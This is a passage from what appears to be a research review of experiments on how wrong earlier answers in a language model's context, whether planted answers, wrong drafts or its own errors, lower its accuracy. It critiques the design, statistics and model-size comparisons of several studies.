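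The researchers also replaced every reply in the same 40 conversations with a placeholder and compared the results with an unedited replay of the final answer. The gain was 0.358 with the short placeholder and 0.367 with the long one, about four times the gain from a single edit. One likely reason is that an error often appears in several replies, so editing one leaves it in the others. The model can also repeat the error in replies it writes after the edit. Both gains come from conversations selected because they had gone wrong, and the average gain over all conversations was far smaller.

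A replay has to reuse the user's recorded messages, so they can refer to a reply that is no longer in the conversation. A real user who received only "Acknowledged" would probably have written something else.

### The conditions a controlled study needs

A study of consistency pressure can separate these influences if it asks the same complete question after each of the following histories:

| History before the final question | Compare with | What the difference measures |
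|---|---|---|
| None, run twice | Each other | Chance |
| The question and a short placeholder | None | Repetition and an extra turn |
| The question and neutral text with as many tokens as the planted answer | Short placeholder | Length |
| The question and a planted wrong answer | Neutral text of the same length | The pull of the wrong answer |
| The question and a planted correct answer | Neutral text of the same length | The pull of a correct answer |
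| The wrong answer in the user's message, with a placeholder as the reply | Wrong answer in the assistant's turn | Who gave the answer |
| The question and the model's own error | The same history with the error replaced by neutral text | The pull of an own error |

The last message should be identical in every condition and should not tell the model to disregard earlier claims. The researcher should run all conditions in the same period on the same system, take several samples per question, and count refusals and copied placeholders separately from wrong answers. If the experiment continues for more turns after an edit, the researcher should also run an unedited replay that regenerates the same turns.

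*The Cost of Conversation* comes closest to this design, but the model's early replies are to incomplete questions. Dutta and colleagues ask complete questions, but a user argues for the wrong answer first. Nam and colleagues avoid both problems by repeating the question after a planted answer. Adding a placeholder and neutral text of matched length to their experiment would supply most of the missing comparisons.

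## Does the pull remain when the model reasons, checks the answer or is told it is wrong?

In most planted-answer experiments, the user just repeats the question. A model might do better if it reasons at length or is told to look for mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9 to 17.5 percent. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems, but fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent on problems from the 2025 competition.

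### Whose draft the model sees

The drafts were wrong solutions from strong open models. For each of eight tests, the researchers ran eight open models without a draft and chose the three most accurate as *anchor models*. They kept a question only if the anchor models had answered it correctly at least twice and wrongly at least twice. The wrong answers provided realistic drafts, and the correct ones showed that the question was solvable.

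This filter left 10 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 13 of the 30 from 2025. Answers to these problems are easier to change, so the drops would probably be smaller on the full tests. If the draft made no difference to the other 20 problems from 2024, GPT-OSS 20B's 34-point drop would shrink to about 11 points.

In the baseline condition, the model receives only the problem and a request to think step by step. In the main condition, a single user message contains instructions, the problem, the draft and then the instructions again. The draft includes the anchor model's written solution but not its hidden reasoning. The model has to go through the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, and label the draft correct or incorrect. It then writes a full solution and may reuse any sound ideas from the draft.

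The draft is not in an assistant turn, and the prompt doesn't say who wrote it. Some drafts come from the model being tested, but only if it is one of the anchor models. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 20B were not anchor models, so none of their results involve their own drafts. The experiment measures how a wrong solution in the prompt affects reasoning, which is broader than consistency pressure.

A model's own earlier answer could affect it more than an answer from someone else. The models Tsui tested were much worse at correcting errors in their own replies than in the user's message. But Ni found no such difference when testing how well a *correct* earlier solution protects Qwen3.5-27B from a wrong suggestion. Showing the solution as the model's own turn reduced the harm from a bare wrong suggestion by 22.3 percentage points, and quoting it as another participant's work reduced it by 22.2. The data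 couldn't rule out a difference of five points, and the comparison didn't include wrong earlier solutions.

### Large drops in open models, small ones in commercial models

Each model answered every problem 16 times per condition. The table gives accuracy without a draft and then with one wrong draft.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% to 88.1% | 87.5% to 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% to 98.8% | 94.2% to 90.4% |
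| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% to 95.0% | 94.2% to 90.4% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 83.8% to 67.5% | 78.4% to 61.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.3% to 43.8% | 66.8% to 55.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.0% to 41.3% | 54.8% to 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51.9% to 17.5% | 51.9% to 18.8% |

The 10 to 20 percent drops reported in the abstract describe the open models. The three commercial models lost only 2 to 3 points on average across the four mathematics tests. GPT-5's 5.8-point drop on AIME 2025 is about three-quarters of one problem out of 13.

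The published confidence intervals make such small differences look more certain than they are. For GPT-OSS 20B on AIME 2024, the interval is 1.5 points either side of 51.9 percent. With 160 answers from a model that is right about half the time, sampling noise would normally give a margin of several points, and the choice of ten problems would add more uncertainty. GPT-OSS 20B's large drops are not in doubt, because it lost between 19 and 38 points on each of the eight tests.

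A few weak models gained slightly on one of the mathematics tests. The drafts came from stronger models, so even a wrong one could contain steps that a weaker model would not have found.

GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.1 percent on AIME 2024 when it was given correct drafts with the same instructions. The long prompt alone therefore can't explain the fall to 17.5 percent, and the score depends heavily on whether the draft is right or wrong. The experiment had no neutral draft, so it can't show how much of the 34-point drop comes from the wrong content and how much from the change of task.

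In one further experiment, GPT-OSS 20B did work from its own answers. Each round used its previous output as the draft, whether right or wrong, and accuracy declined over the rounds. The earlier formula for repeated switching predicts such a decline. With a correct draft the model goes wrong 26.9 percent of the time, and with a wrong draft it recovers 17.5 percent of the time. If those rates held in every round, accuracy on AIME 2024 would fall from 52 percent toward

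17.5 / (26.9 + 17.5) = 39 percent

This is only a rough guide, because the two rates come from other models' drafts and vary between problems.

### How closely the new solution resembles the draft

Accuracy can drop either because the model followed the draft or because the draft distracted it. To distinguish the two, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where players combine four whole numbers to make 24, using each number once. Any solution can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. *Tree edit distance* is the smallest number of points that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into another.

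Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (4 × 6) + (2 − 1), which makes 25. The correct solution (4 × 6) × (2 − 1) is one change away, because only the plus sign differs. Another correct solution, (4 − 1) × (2 + 6), is five changes away.

For each puzzle, the researchers measured how far the model's answers were from the wrong draft, both when the model could see the draft and when it couldn't. The distance without the draft in view is a baseline, since two attempts at the same puzzle will be somewhat alike anyway. Across the models, answers were significantly closer to the draft when the model could see it. This remained true when the researchers removed the permission to reuse sound ideas.

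Accuracy also fell, from 78.3 to 41.6 percent for GPT-OSS 20B and from 79.5 to 56.7 percent for OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B, even though checking a solution to this puzzle takes only a few sums.

The correct solution one change away shows that a short distance is not in itself a mistake. Cheng and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that models follow the draft's reasoning. But they compared only the final expressions, so a model could instead have reasoned differently and then slightly repaired the draft.

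### Telling the model to check, or that the draft is wrong

Two variations changed what the model was told about the draft. One removed the instruction to check it but still asked for a correct solution if the draft was wrong. The other kept that instruction, stated repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and told the model not to copy it.

| Test and model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, not told to check | Draft labeled wrong |
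|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024** | | | | |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 26.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 44.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 39.4% | 64.9% |
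| Qwen3 32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 22.7% | 54.9% |

The instruction to check accounts for most of GPT-OSS 20B's drop on AIME 2024. Without it, the wrong draft lowered the model's score by 11 points instead of 34. On the other three mathematics tests, the draft alone lowered the score by 5 to 16 points, and the instruction lowered it by another 17 to 28. The headline figure for this model therefore reflects both the wrong draft and the model's difficulty with checking. On GPQA's science questions, the same instruction raised OpenReasoning-Nemotron's and Qwen3's scores by 10 to 12 points, so checking isn't harmful in general.

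A much smaller prompt can also make a model check its work. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error in a model's own reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent on average. The models could often correct these errors but did not do so unprompted.

Labeling the draft as wrong helped some models far more than others. OpenReasoning-Nemotron nearly returned to its original score on GPQA, while GPT-OSS 120B did much worse on AIME 2024 with the label than without it. In the Game of 24, answers written after seeing the labeled draft still resembled it more than answers written without the draft.

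The score without a draft is too low a standard when the draft is labeled wrong, because on a four-option question the label rules out one option. If a model would choose the correct option 67 percent of the time and the draft's option 25 percent of the time, dropping the draft's option would raise its accuracy to 67/75, or 89 percent. This probably helps explain why five of six models scored higher with a draft labeled wrong than with no draft on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test. The sixth, GPT-OSS 20B, scored lower. On GPQA, which also has four options, all six models scored lower with the labeled draft than without one, despite the extra information.

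### When the model itself judges the draft wrong

A model might repeat an error only because it doesn't notice the error. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at responses where the model had labeled the draft incorrect. On AIME 2024, OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B got 93.3 percent of these right, compared with 83.8 percent when it had no draft. GPT-OSS 20B got 28.5 percent right, far below the 51.9 percent it got without a draft.

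The gain for OpenReasoning-Nemotron is not evidence that wrong drafts help, because a model that can solve a problem is also more likely to notice a mistake in a draft. Suppose a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time, whatever the draft contains. It always rejects the draft when it finds the right answer, and half the time when it doesn't. In 100 attempts, it rejects the draft 80 times and is right in 60 of those. Accuracy in the selected responses, those that reject the draft, is then 75 percent, even though the draft had no effect.

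The selection also changes the set of questions. For OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B, only 293 of the 569 MMLU-Redux questions had at least one response that rejected the draft. These questions were easier for the model: its accuracy without a draft was 77.1 percent on them and 67.2 percent on the full set. Cheng and colleagues recalculated the baseline for these questions, but this can't correct for the selection of responses within each question.

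The same bias makes GPT-OSS 20B's result more convincing. Selecting the responses that rejected the draft should have raised the model's accuracy, but it was still 23 points below the baseline. Failing to spot the error therefore can't fully explain this model's drop in accuracy.

### Corrections within a conversation

Two experiments tested corrections when the model itself had given the wrong answer in an assistant turn. In *The Cost of Conversation*, the user gives clues about a video one at a time. If the model had already given a wrong answer, the researchers added a user message before the last clue. In it, the user named that answer, said it was incorrect and asked the model to revise it using all the clues. The table compares this correction with removing the earlier replies.

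| Model | Replies kept | User corrects the error | Replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.7% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 15.0% | 16.0% | 37.0% |

The correction clearly helped only InternVL. The first three models were each tested on 150 questions, so the small gains for Qwen and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. LLaVA, tested on 100 questions, gained 1 point from the correction and 22 from masking its replies. The correction should have had an advantage over masking, because it ruled out a wrong candidate while masking gave the models no new information.

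Ni instead told the model the right answer, using questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time. When its earlier reply was absent, the model corrected 80.2 percent of its errors after another participant stated the correct option without explanation. This fell to 23.3 percent when the model could see its own wrong reasoning and answer. After Ni subtracted the corrections that the model made without advice, seeing its earlier reply still reduced the benefit of being told the answer by 40 percentage points.

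An explanation had more effect than the bare statement. When the participant also explained why the option was correct, the model fixed 95.0 percent of its errors without its earlier reply and 71.4 percent with it. After the same subtraction, the gap between these two rates was no longer statistically reliable. The model wrote only a few sentences of reasoning in these tests, with its longer thinking mode switched off.

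Error messages from software can fail in a similar way. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that use software tools by writing commands, known as calls. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again. The log-probability rose by an average of 17.4, which multiplies the probability by about 35 million. The factor can be this large because any exact string of text is very unlikely before it has appeared.

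Most of the increase remained when a neutral message replaced the error message, so it came mainly from having the call in the transcript. On one set of tasks, the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty input again. On a set of programming tasks, it made a repeat slightly less likely, so the models could sometimes use the feedback.

### A wrong earlier answer next to the evidence

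Pagadala and colleagues gave models documents they could use to check an earlier answer. The net loss of 16.1 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, described earlier, comes from the complete-evidence condition, where the passages totaled at most 3,000 words and always included one with the correct answer. The researchers ran the same test on three other open models.

In the main comparison, an assistant turn gave the wrong answer that the model had produced without documents, in the form "The answer is ...". The user's next message supplied the passages and asked for a final answer. The baseline used the same passages in the same order but omitted the assistant's answer.

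| Model | Questions | Correct without earlier answer | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 523 | 73.2% | 102 | 18 | −16.1 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 493 | 94.9% | 17 | 7 | −2.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 542 | 96.5% | 7 | 1 | −1.1 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 285 | 93.7% | 10 | 10 | 0.0 points |

Nemotron 3 Nano, a different model from the OpenReasoning-Nemotron that Cheng and colleagues tested, lost 102 answers. In 82 of those cases, it changed to the specific wrong answer in the history. Random sampling would not concentrate the losses on that answer, so most of them probably reflect the pull of the earlier answer.

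The baseline has no placeholder assistant turn, so the comparison also includes the effect of an extra turn. A more hesitant version of the earlier reply is a partial control. When that reply called the same answer a best guess and said it was not sure, Nemotron repeated the answer in 7.5 percent of responses, compared with 27.5 percent after the confident version. The two histories have the same turns and name the same answer, so the tone of the earlier reply has a large effect.

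Each model received only the questions it had first answered wrongly, so the four sets of questions differed. The gap between the models remains on the 122 questions that all four received. On these, Nemotron repeated its confident earlier answer 25 times, Qwen 4 times, GPT-OSS 3 times and Gemma once.

Nemotron's lower baseline explains only part of the difference. Its fall from 73.2 to 57.2 percent is a shift of about 0.7 in log-odds. The other models start near 95 percent, where the same shift would be a drop of 3 to 6 points, but they dropped by 2 points or less. This calculation is approximate because it treats each average as if it applied to every question.

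Another possible explanation is that Nemotron reasoned less. In a smaller test with the same standard instructions, its replies averaged 8 tokens, barely enough to state an answer, while Qwen's averaged 676. If the models behaved the same way in the main test, Nemotron may have answered before comparing the passages with its earlier answer. Running each model with reasoning on and off would test this.

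The smaller test also suggests that clear evidence can overcome the pull without much reasoning. It used short excerpts chosen to settle nine questions, and the hesitant wording for the earlier answer. None of the 90 responses from five models, including Nemotron, repeated the wrong answer. In a follow-up with more questions for two of the models, one of 66 responses did. Both the excerpts and the wording differed from the main comparison, so either could explain why the models rarely repeated the wrong answer.

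Pagadala and colleagues also told the models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and look for evidence for or against it. This mainly made Nemotron abstain more often. Over 72 responses, half of them with excerpts that didn't contain the answer, it abstained 13 times instead of 2. Its correct answers fell from 31 to 29, its repetitions of the wrong answer from 12 to 10, and its other wrong answers from 27 to 15.

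## How does the effect vary across model families and sizes?

Nemotron 3 Nano lost 16 percentage points when its own wrong answer was in the context, while Qwen3.5 35B lost none. The two models come from different companies and differ in how much they reason before replying, so the gap may be unrelated to their size. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the same family. The larger models did better in long conversations, but errors in the conversation still made them less accurate. This effect disappeared when the models could think before answering.

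### Keeping a running sum

In this task, the model keeps a running total over many turns. The first message contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each later turn, the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and replies with the new total. If the total is −31 and the next word is "alarm", worth 88, the correct reply is 57.

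The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. All the models except the two smallest, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Models' accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. If accuracy had stayed constant at p, a model's chance of getting through t turns without a mistake would have been pᵗ, which at 99 percent per turn falls to one half after 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline. A longer input might make models less accurate whatever it contains, or a model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely, which they call *self-conditioning*.

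To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of conversation length, they replaced the model's earlier replies with totals they had generated in the same format, and chose what share of those totals would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn, such as turn 100. An error-free history, which they call "healed", is the control for length. If accuracy with a healed history is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, the longer conversation caused the drop. Adding errors hardly changes the history's length, so any further loss comes from the errors.

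The paper scores only the latest step, even when the history contains a false total. If the history gives the total as 40 when it should be 50, and the next word is worth 7, then 47 is correct. Without this rule, a wrong total in the history would make the next answer wrong too.

Each turn asks for a new total, so the model can't fail just by repeating a planted answer. The experiment tests whether a record of mistakes leads to more mistakes, which is a broader effect than the influence of one wrong answer on a repeat of the same question.

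A healed history is also a better control than a summary. Şenol ran 100-turn dialogues with three models, whose accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. In dialogues where the questions never became harder, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10 to 14 percent with the full history and 82 to 86 percent with a verified summary of the current state. But the summary is both correct and shorter, so this comparison can't separate the effect of errors from the effect of length.

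### Larger models and errors in the history

When the history was healed, so that it contained only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size. Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B) were nearly perfect, so 100 turns of correct history barely reduced their accuracy. All three became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased.

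It is less clear whether larger models are *more* susceptible. Sinha and colleagues conclude in the text that larger size does not mitigate self-conditioning, but in the caption to their main graph they say that it increases self-conditioning.

The stronger claim depends on how one compares models that start from different accuracies. As with easy and hard questions, the same shift in log-odds can lower accuracy by different amounts. A small model that falls from 20 to 6 percent loses 14 percentage points and a large one that falls from 80 to 50 percent loses 30, but both shift by about 1.4 in log-odds.

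The samples are also too small to rank the models precisely. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model, which gives a standard error of 5 points when accuracy is 50 percent. They ran only 20 to 50 for the largest models, which raises the standard error to between 7 and 11 points. That is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not to tell which of two large models dropped further.

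### Models that think before they answer

Qwen3 models can run with or without *thinking*, which is reasoning they write before the reply and the software then removes from the history. With thinking off, their accuracy at turn 100 fell as the error rate rose, but with thinking on it stayed about the same, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Removing the old reasoning may also help the models approach each turn independently. They read some of the reasoning and found no references to the models' earlier answers.

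This last observation seems to conflict with the scoring. A model that ignores its earlier answers has to add up all the words' values again, which gives the true total. If the previous total in the history is false, the true total is a wrong step by the paper's definition, so such a model should have scored badly. Either the models did use the previous total, or the researchers scored these runs against the true total. If they used the true total, the comparison with thinking turned off is fair only if they scored those runs the same way.

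Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step in their visible replies still became less accurate as the error rate rose. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the conversation, because without it they stopped reasoning. For this test, the researchers generated reasoning to match each planted total, so the history contained faulty working as well as wrong totals.

Thinking doesn't protect Qwen3 models in every setting. Cheng and colleagues also ran them with thinking on, and a wrong draft lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 65 to 41 percent. The draft was an attempt at the same problem, and the researchers told the model to examine it. In the running-sum task, by contrast, a thinking model can find the answer from the dictionary and the list of words without using the earlier totals.

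### False claims within one reply

Chakrabarti studied whether one false claim makes another more likely in the same reply, and whether this depends on model size. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers with thinking off. Claude split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. A claim counted as false if the evidence did not support it.

Chakrabarti then calculated, across pairs of neighboring claims, how often the second claim was false when the first was true and when the first was false. The table covers only mixed replies, which contain at least one true claim and one false claim. This is meant to exclude topics about which a model knows everything or nothing. The last two columns are derived from the published rates.

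| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points | 0.90 |

The paper bases its claim that bigger models snowball mistakes faster on the ratio, which rises with each increase in model size. The difference rises only between the two smallest models, then stays at 20 or 21 points. The increase measured in log-odds also comes almost entirely between 0.6B and 1.7B. Above 1.7B, the ratio keeps growing mainly because larger models make fewer false claims after a true one, which shrinks the ratio's denominator.

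The smallest model could not have had a high ratio. It makes a false claim after a true one 74 percent of the time, so even if every false claim were followed by another, its ratio would be only 1.35 (1/0.74).

Counting true claims instead of false ones reverses the trend above 1.7B, so by this measure the 8B model is less affected than the 1.7B model. In the 0.6B model, a true claim is 1.30 times as likely after a true claim as after a false one. The ratio is 1.63 for the 1.7B model, 1.53 for the 4B model and 1.42 for the 8B model.

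After a false claim, the larger 8B model still makes another less often than the 0.6B model does (50 percent of the time versus 80 percent).

The choice of measure matters even more for the paper's largest figure, a 39-fold growth in "knowledge degradation" between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B on biographies. Knowledge degradation is the rise in the rate of false claims from the start of a reply to the end, divided by the rate at the start. It was 5.8 percent for the smaller model and 229.6 percent for the larger one. But the smaller model started with 90 percent of its claims false, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11 percent, while the larger model started at 14 percent. The rates of false claims rose by about 5 and 32 percentage points, a sixfold difference, and the slopes in log-odds were 0.82 and 1.65, a twofold difference. Details late in a biography may also be more obscure than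 those at the beginning, so the rise need not come from earlier mistakes.

### Does the first false claim cause the second?

Chakrabarti observed these pairs of claims and did not plant the first one. The difference in the table is the trace minus 1, using the same trace that Simhi and colleagues calculated for conversations, and the same objection applies. Some topics are harder than others, so false claims will cluster in the same replies even if no claim influences the next.

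The variation between replies is large enough to matter. In Chakrabarti's statistical fit for the 8B model, the underlying rate of supported claims varies between replies with a standard deviation of about 1.2 in log-odds. Suppose 23 percent of claims were false in half of the replies and 77 percent in the other half, which is one standard deviation either side of an even chance. A false claim would then be 29 percentage points more likely after a false claim than after a true one, even if earlier claims had no influence on later ones.

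Restricting the analysis to mixed replies removes the most extreme ones and reduces the difference for the 8B model from 42 to 21 points. The remaining replies can still vary widely in difficulty. The restriction also selects different material for each model, keeping 30 percent of the pairs for the 0.6B model and 75 percent for the 8B model.

The paper's intervention does not settle this question. While a model wrote the text between two false claims, a larger model from the same family helped adjust the smaller model's next-token probabilities. This prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims, depending on the model and the strength of the adjustment. The first false claim stayed in the text throughout, so the experiment can't show what it contributed.

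Chakrabarti also selected cases in which the second claim had been false, so rewriting it could only leave it false or make it true. For the 8B model, the adjustment prevented 33 to 39 percent of the second false claims. But the table shows that half of this model's claims that follow a false one are true, so regenerating the second claim without the adjustment might have prevented as many. A harmless change to the same tokens would have been a useful control.

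### Smaller and larger models on the same questions

The fairest comparison of sizes comes from the Game of 24 puzzles in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Six of their models, in three pairs, solved 75 to 80 percent of the same 653 puzzles without a draft. Both models in each pair also used the same temperature. The table gives their accuracy without a draft and with one wrong draft.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
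|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 78.3% to 41.6% | 77.3% to 56.9% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron, 7B and 32B | 75.4% to 46.0% | 79.5% to 56.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 76.3% to 32.9% | 78.5% to 43.4% |

The larger model lost fewer points in all three families: 20 versus 37 in GPT-OSS, 23 versus 29 in OpenReasoning-Nemotron, and 35 versus 43 in Qwen3. Family mattered about as much as size. OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B and Qwen3 32B are the same size and started within about a point of each other, but Qwen3 lost 12 more points.

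Cheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that size does not substantially reduce the effect, and their other tests give mixed results. GPT-OSS 120B lost less than GPT-OSS 20B on all eight tests, but OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B lost more than its 7B version on six of the eight.

The largest gap of this kind came from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, where the 32B model lost 23 points and the 7B model lost 8. The models started at 77 and 44 percent, so the point losses are not directly comparable. But the larger model also lost more in log-odds (1.06 versus 0.35), so the different starting points don't explain the gap.

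These tests put the draft in the user's message, whether the tested model or another one wrote it. Studies that put wrong answers in the assistant's turn offer fewer pairs of models to compare. Nam and colleagues found that after two planted turns, Gemma 2 9B repeated the planted option in 70 percent of its errors and Gemma 2 2B in 45 percent. In Llama, the share was slightly lower for the 8B model (64 percent) than for the 3B model (66 percent). All the models received questions from the same test, but each share covers only the questions that model got wrong, so the shares are based on different sets of questions.

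In *The Cost of Conversation*, deleting the earlier replies raised accuracy by 10 points for InternVL3.5-8B and by 12 for the 14B version. Both models did the same tasks, but each model's context contained its own earlier replies, so the errors in those replies differed. Neither this pair nor the planted-answer pairs support the idea that larger models are generally safer.

### Why the questions must be the same

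Many studies select questions separately for each model, usually keeping those it answers correctly when asked fresh. A larger model then gets a longer and probably harder list. Dutta and colleagues measured how often three sizes of Qwen 3.5 adopted a false answer under pressure from a user, first on each model's own list and then on the 78 questions all three had answered correctly. Comparing the two sets of results can show how much the choice of questions matters.

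| Comparison | Fall in adoption, separate lists | Fall in adoption, shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| From 2B to 4B | 7.1 points | 12.8 points |
| From 4B to 9B | 27.2 points | 32.1 points |
| From 2B to 9B | 34.3 points | 44.9 points |

Using a separate question list for each model made the difference between the smallest and largest models look about 10 points smaller. This is probably because the 9B model's list of 287 questions included many on which its knowledge was weaker, while the 2B model's list had only 97 questions.

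This result concerns pressure from a user, not the influence of the model's own earlier answer. It also doesn't extend to every family, since Llama 3.2 adopted the false answer in 96 percent of cases at both 1B and 3B. But with both rates so close to 100 percent, the test had little chance of detecting a difference between the two sizes.

The coding test by Nam and colleagues can't be used to rank models, because each model received its own set of previously failed problems. They warn in the caption to their graph that scores should be compared only within a model.

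Shared questions also need usable answers in every condition. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested 13 models that process images or sound. For each comparison of single-turn with multi-turn accuracy, it includes only questions with a valid answer in both conditions. It then counts how many answers changed from correct to wrong with the history, and how many changed from wrong to correct. If a model often gave unreadable answers in long conversations, leaving out those questions in only the multi-turn condition would distort its score.

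If a small model has to answer every shared question correctly, the set will contain only fairly easy questions, and a larger model may look fully resistant on it. The 78 shared questions can show that Qwen 3.5 9B is more resistant on questions all three sizes can answer, but not how it behaves on questions only the 9B model can answer.

### Starting accuracy, temperature and training

Models with different fresh accuracy are hard to compare, even on the same questions. A researcher can choose questions on which the models have about equal fresh accuracy, as happened by chance with the Game of 24, or compare changes in log-odds, ideally question by question. Log-odds calculated from average accuracy are only a rough substitute, because they treat every question as equally hard.

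Decoding settings can change the result as much as size does. On a subset of 32 prompts, Chakrabarti repeated the measurement of neighboring claims at three temperatures:

| Temperature | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 2.05 | 2.14 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.85 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

At a temperature of zero, the 0.6B model had about the same ratio as the 1.7B model at a temperature of 1. The 8B model's ratio ranked highest at the two higher temperatures but below the 4B model's at zero. With only 32 prompts, some of this variation is noise. Still, a study that ran one model at zero and another at 1 could easily report an effect of model size that came from the temperature settings.

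Cheng and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, running the GPT-OSS models at a temperature of 1.0 and the other open models at 0.6. This reflects how people are advised to use the models, but comparisons between GPT-OSS and Qwen3 then include a difference in temperature.

Models with the same brand name may also differ in more than size. Dutta and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters adopted false answers in 92.5 percent of cases, while one with 8 billion did so in 51.7 percent. The small difference in size can't plausibly explain this gap. The 8B model is a later release built on a newer Qwen model, and Dutta and colleagues caution against treating the DeepSeek models as one family that varies only in scale. The two models were also tested on separate lists of questions.

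### Which recent models have researchers tested?

Most experiments on the newest models did not use planted answers. Huang and Zhang showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 their own earlier answers, mainly to moral questions. Dutta and colleagues applied user pressure to Qwen 3.8 27B and two versions of Gemma 4. The planted-answer experiments by Nam and colleagues include models up to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cheng and colleagues gave wrong drafts to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only on competition mathematics because of the cost.

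Sinha and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 only in a test of how many numbers a model can add in a single turn. With at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. The test included no history with errors, so it doesn't show whether either model is susceptible to self-conditioning.

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Philippe Laban and his team measured how much accuracy models lose when a user spreads a task over several messages. The loss fell from 39 percent in earlier models to 33 percent in models from GPT-5 onward. Some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming tasks.

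*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Spreading the task over several turns lowered average accuracy by 36.3 percentage points. Adding a neutral clarification that left the task unchanged lowered it by another 4.4 points, with a drop in every model. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 percent accuracy in every multi-turn version of the programming tasks, but losses were larger on database, function-calling and mathematics tasks.

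As in *The Cost of Conversation*, these losses may reflect both the influence of premature answers and the difficulty of gathering instructions from several messages. A newer model could therefore do better on such a test because it gathers information better, even if a wrong answer in its history influences it as strongly as before.
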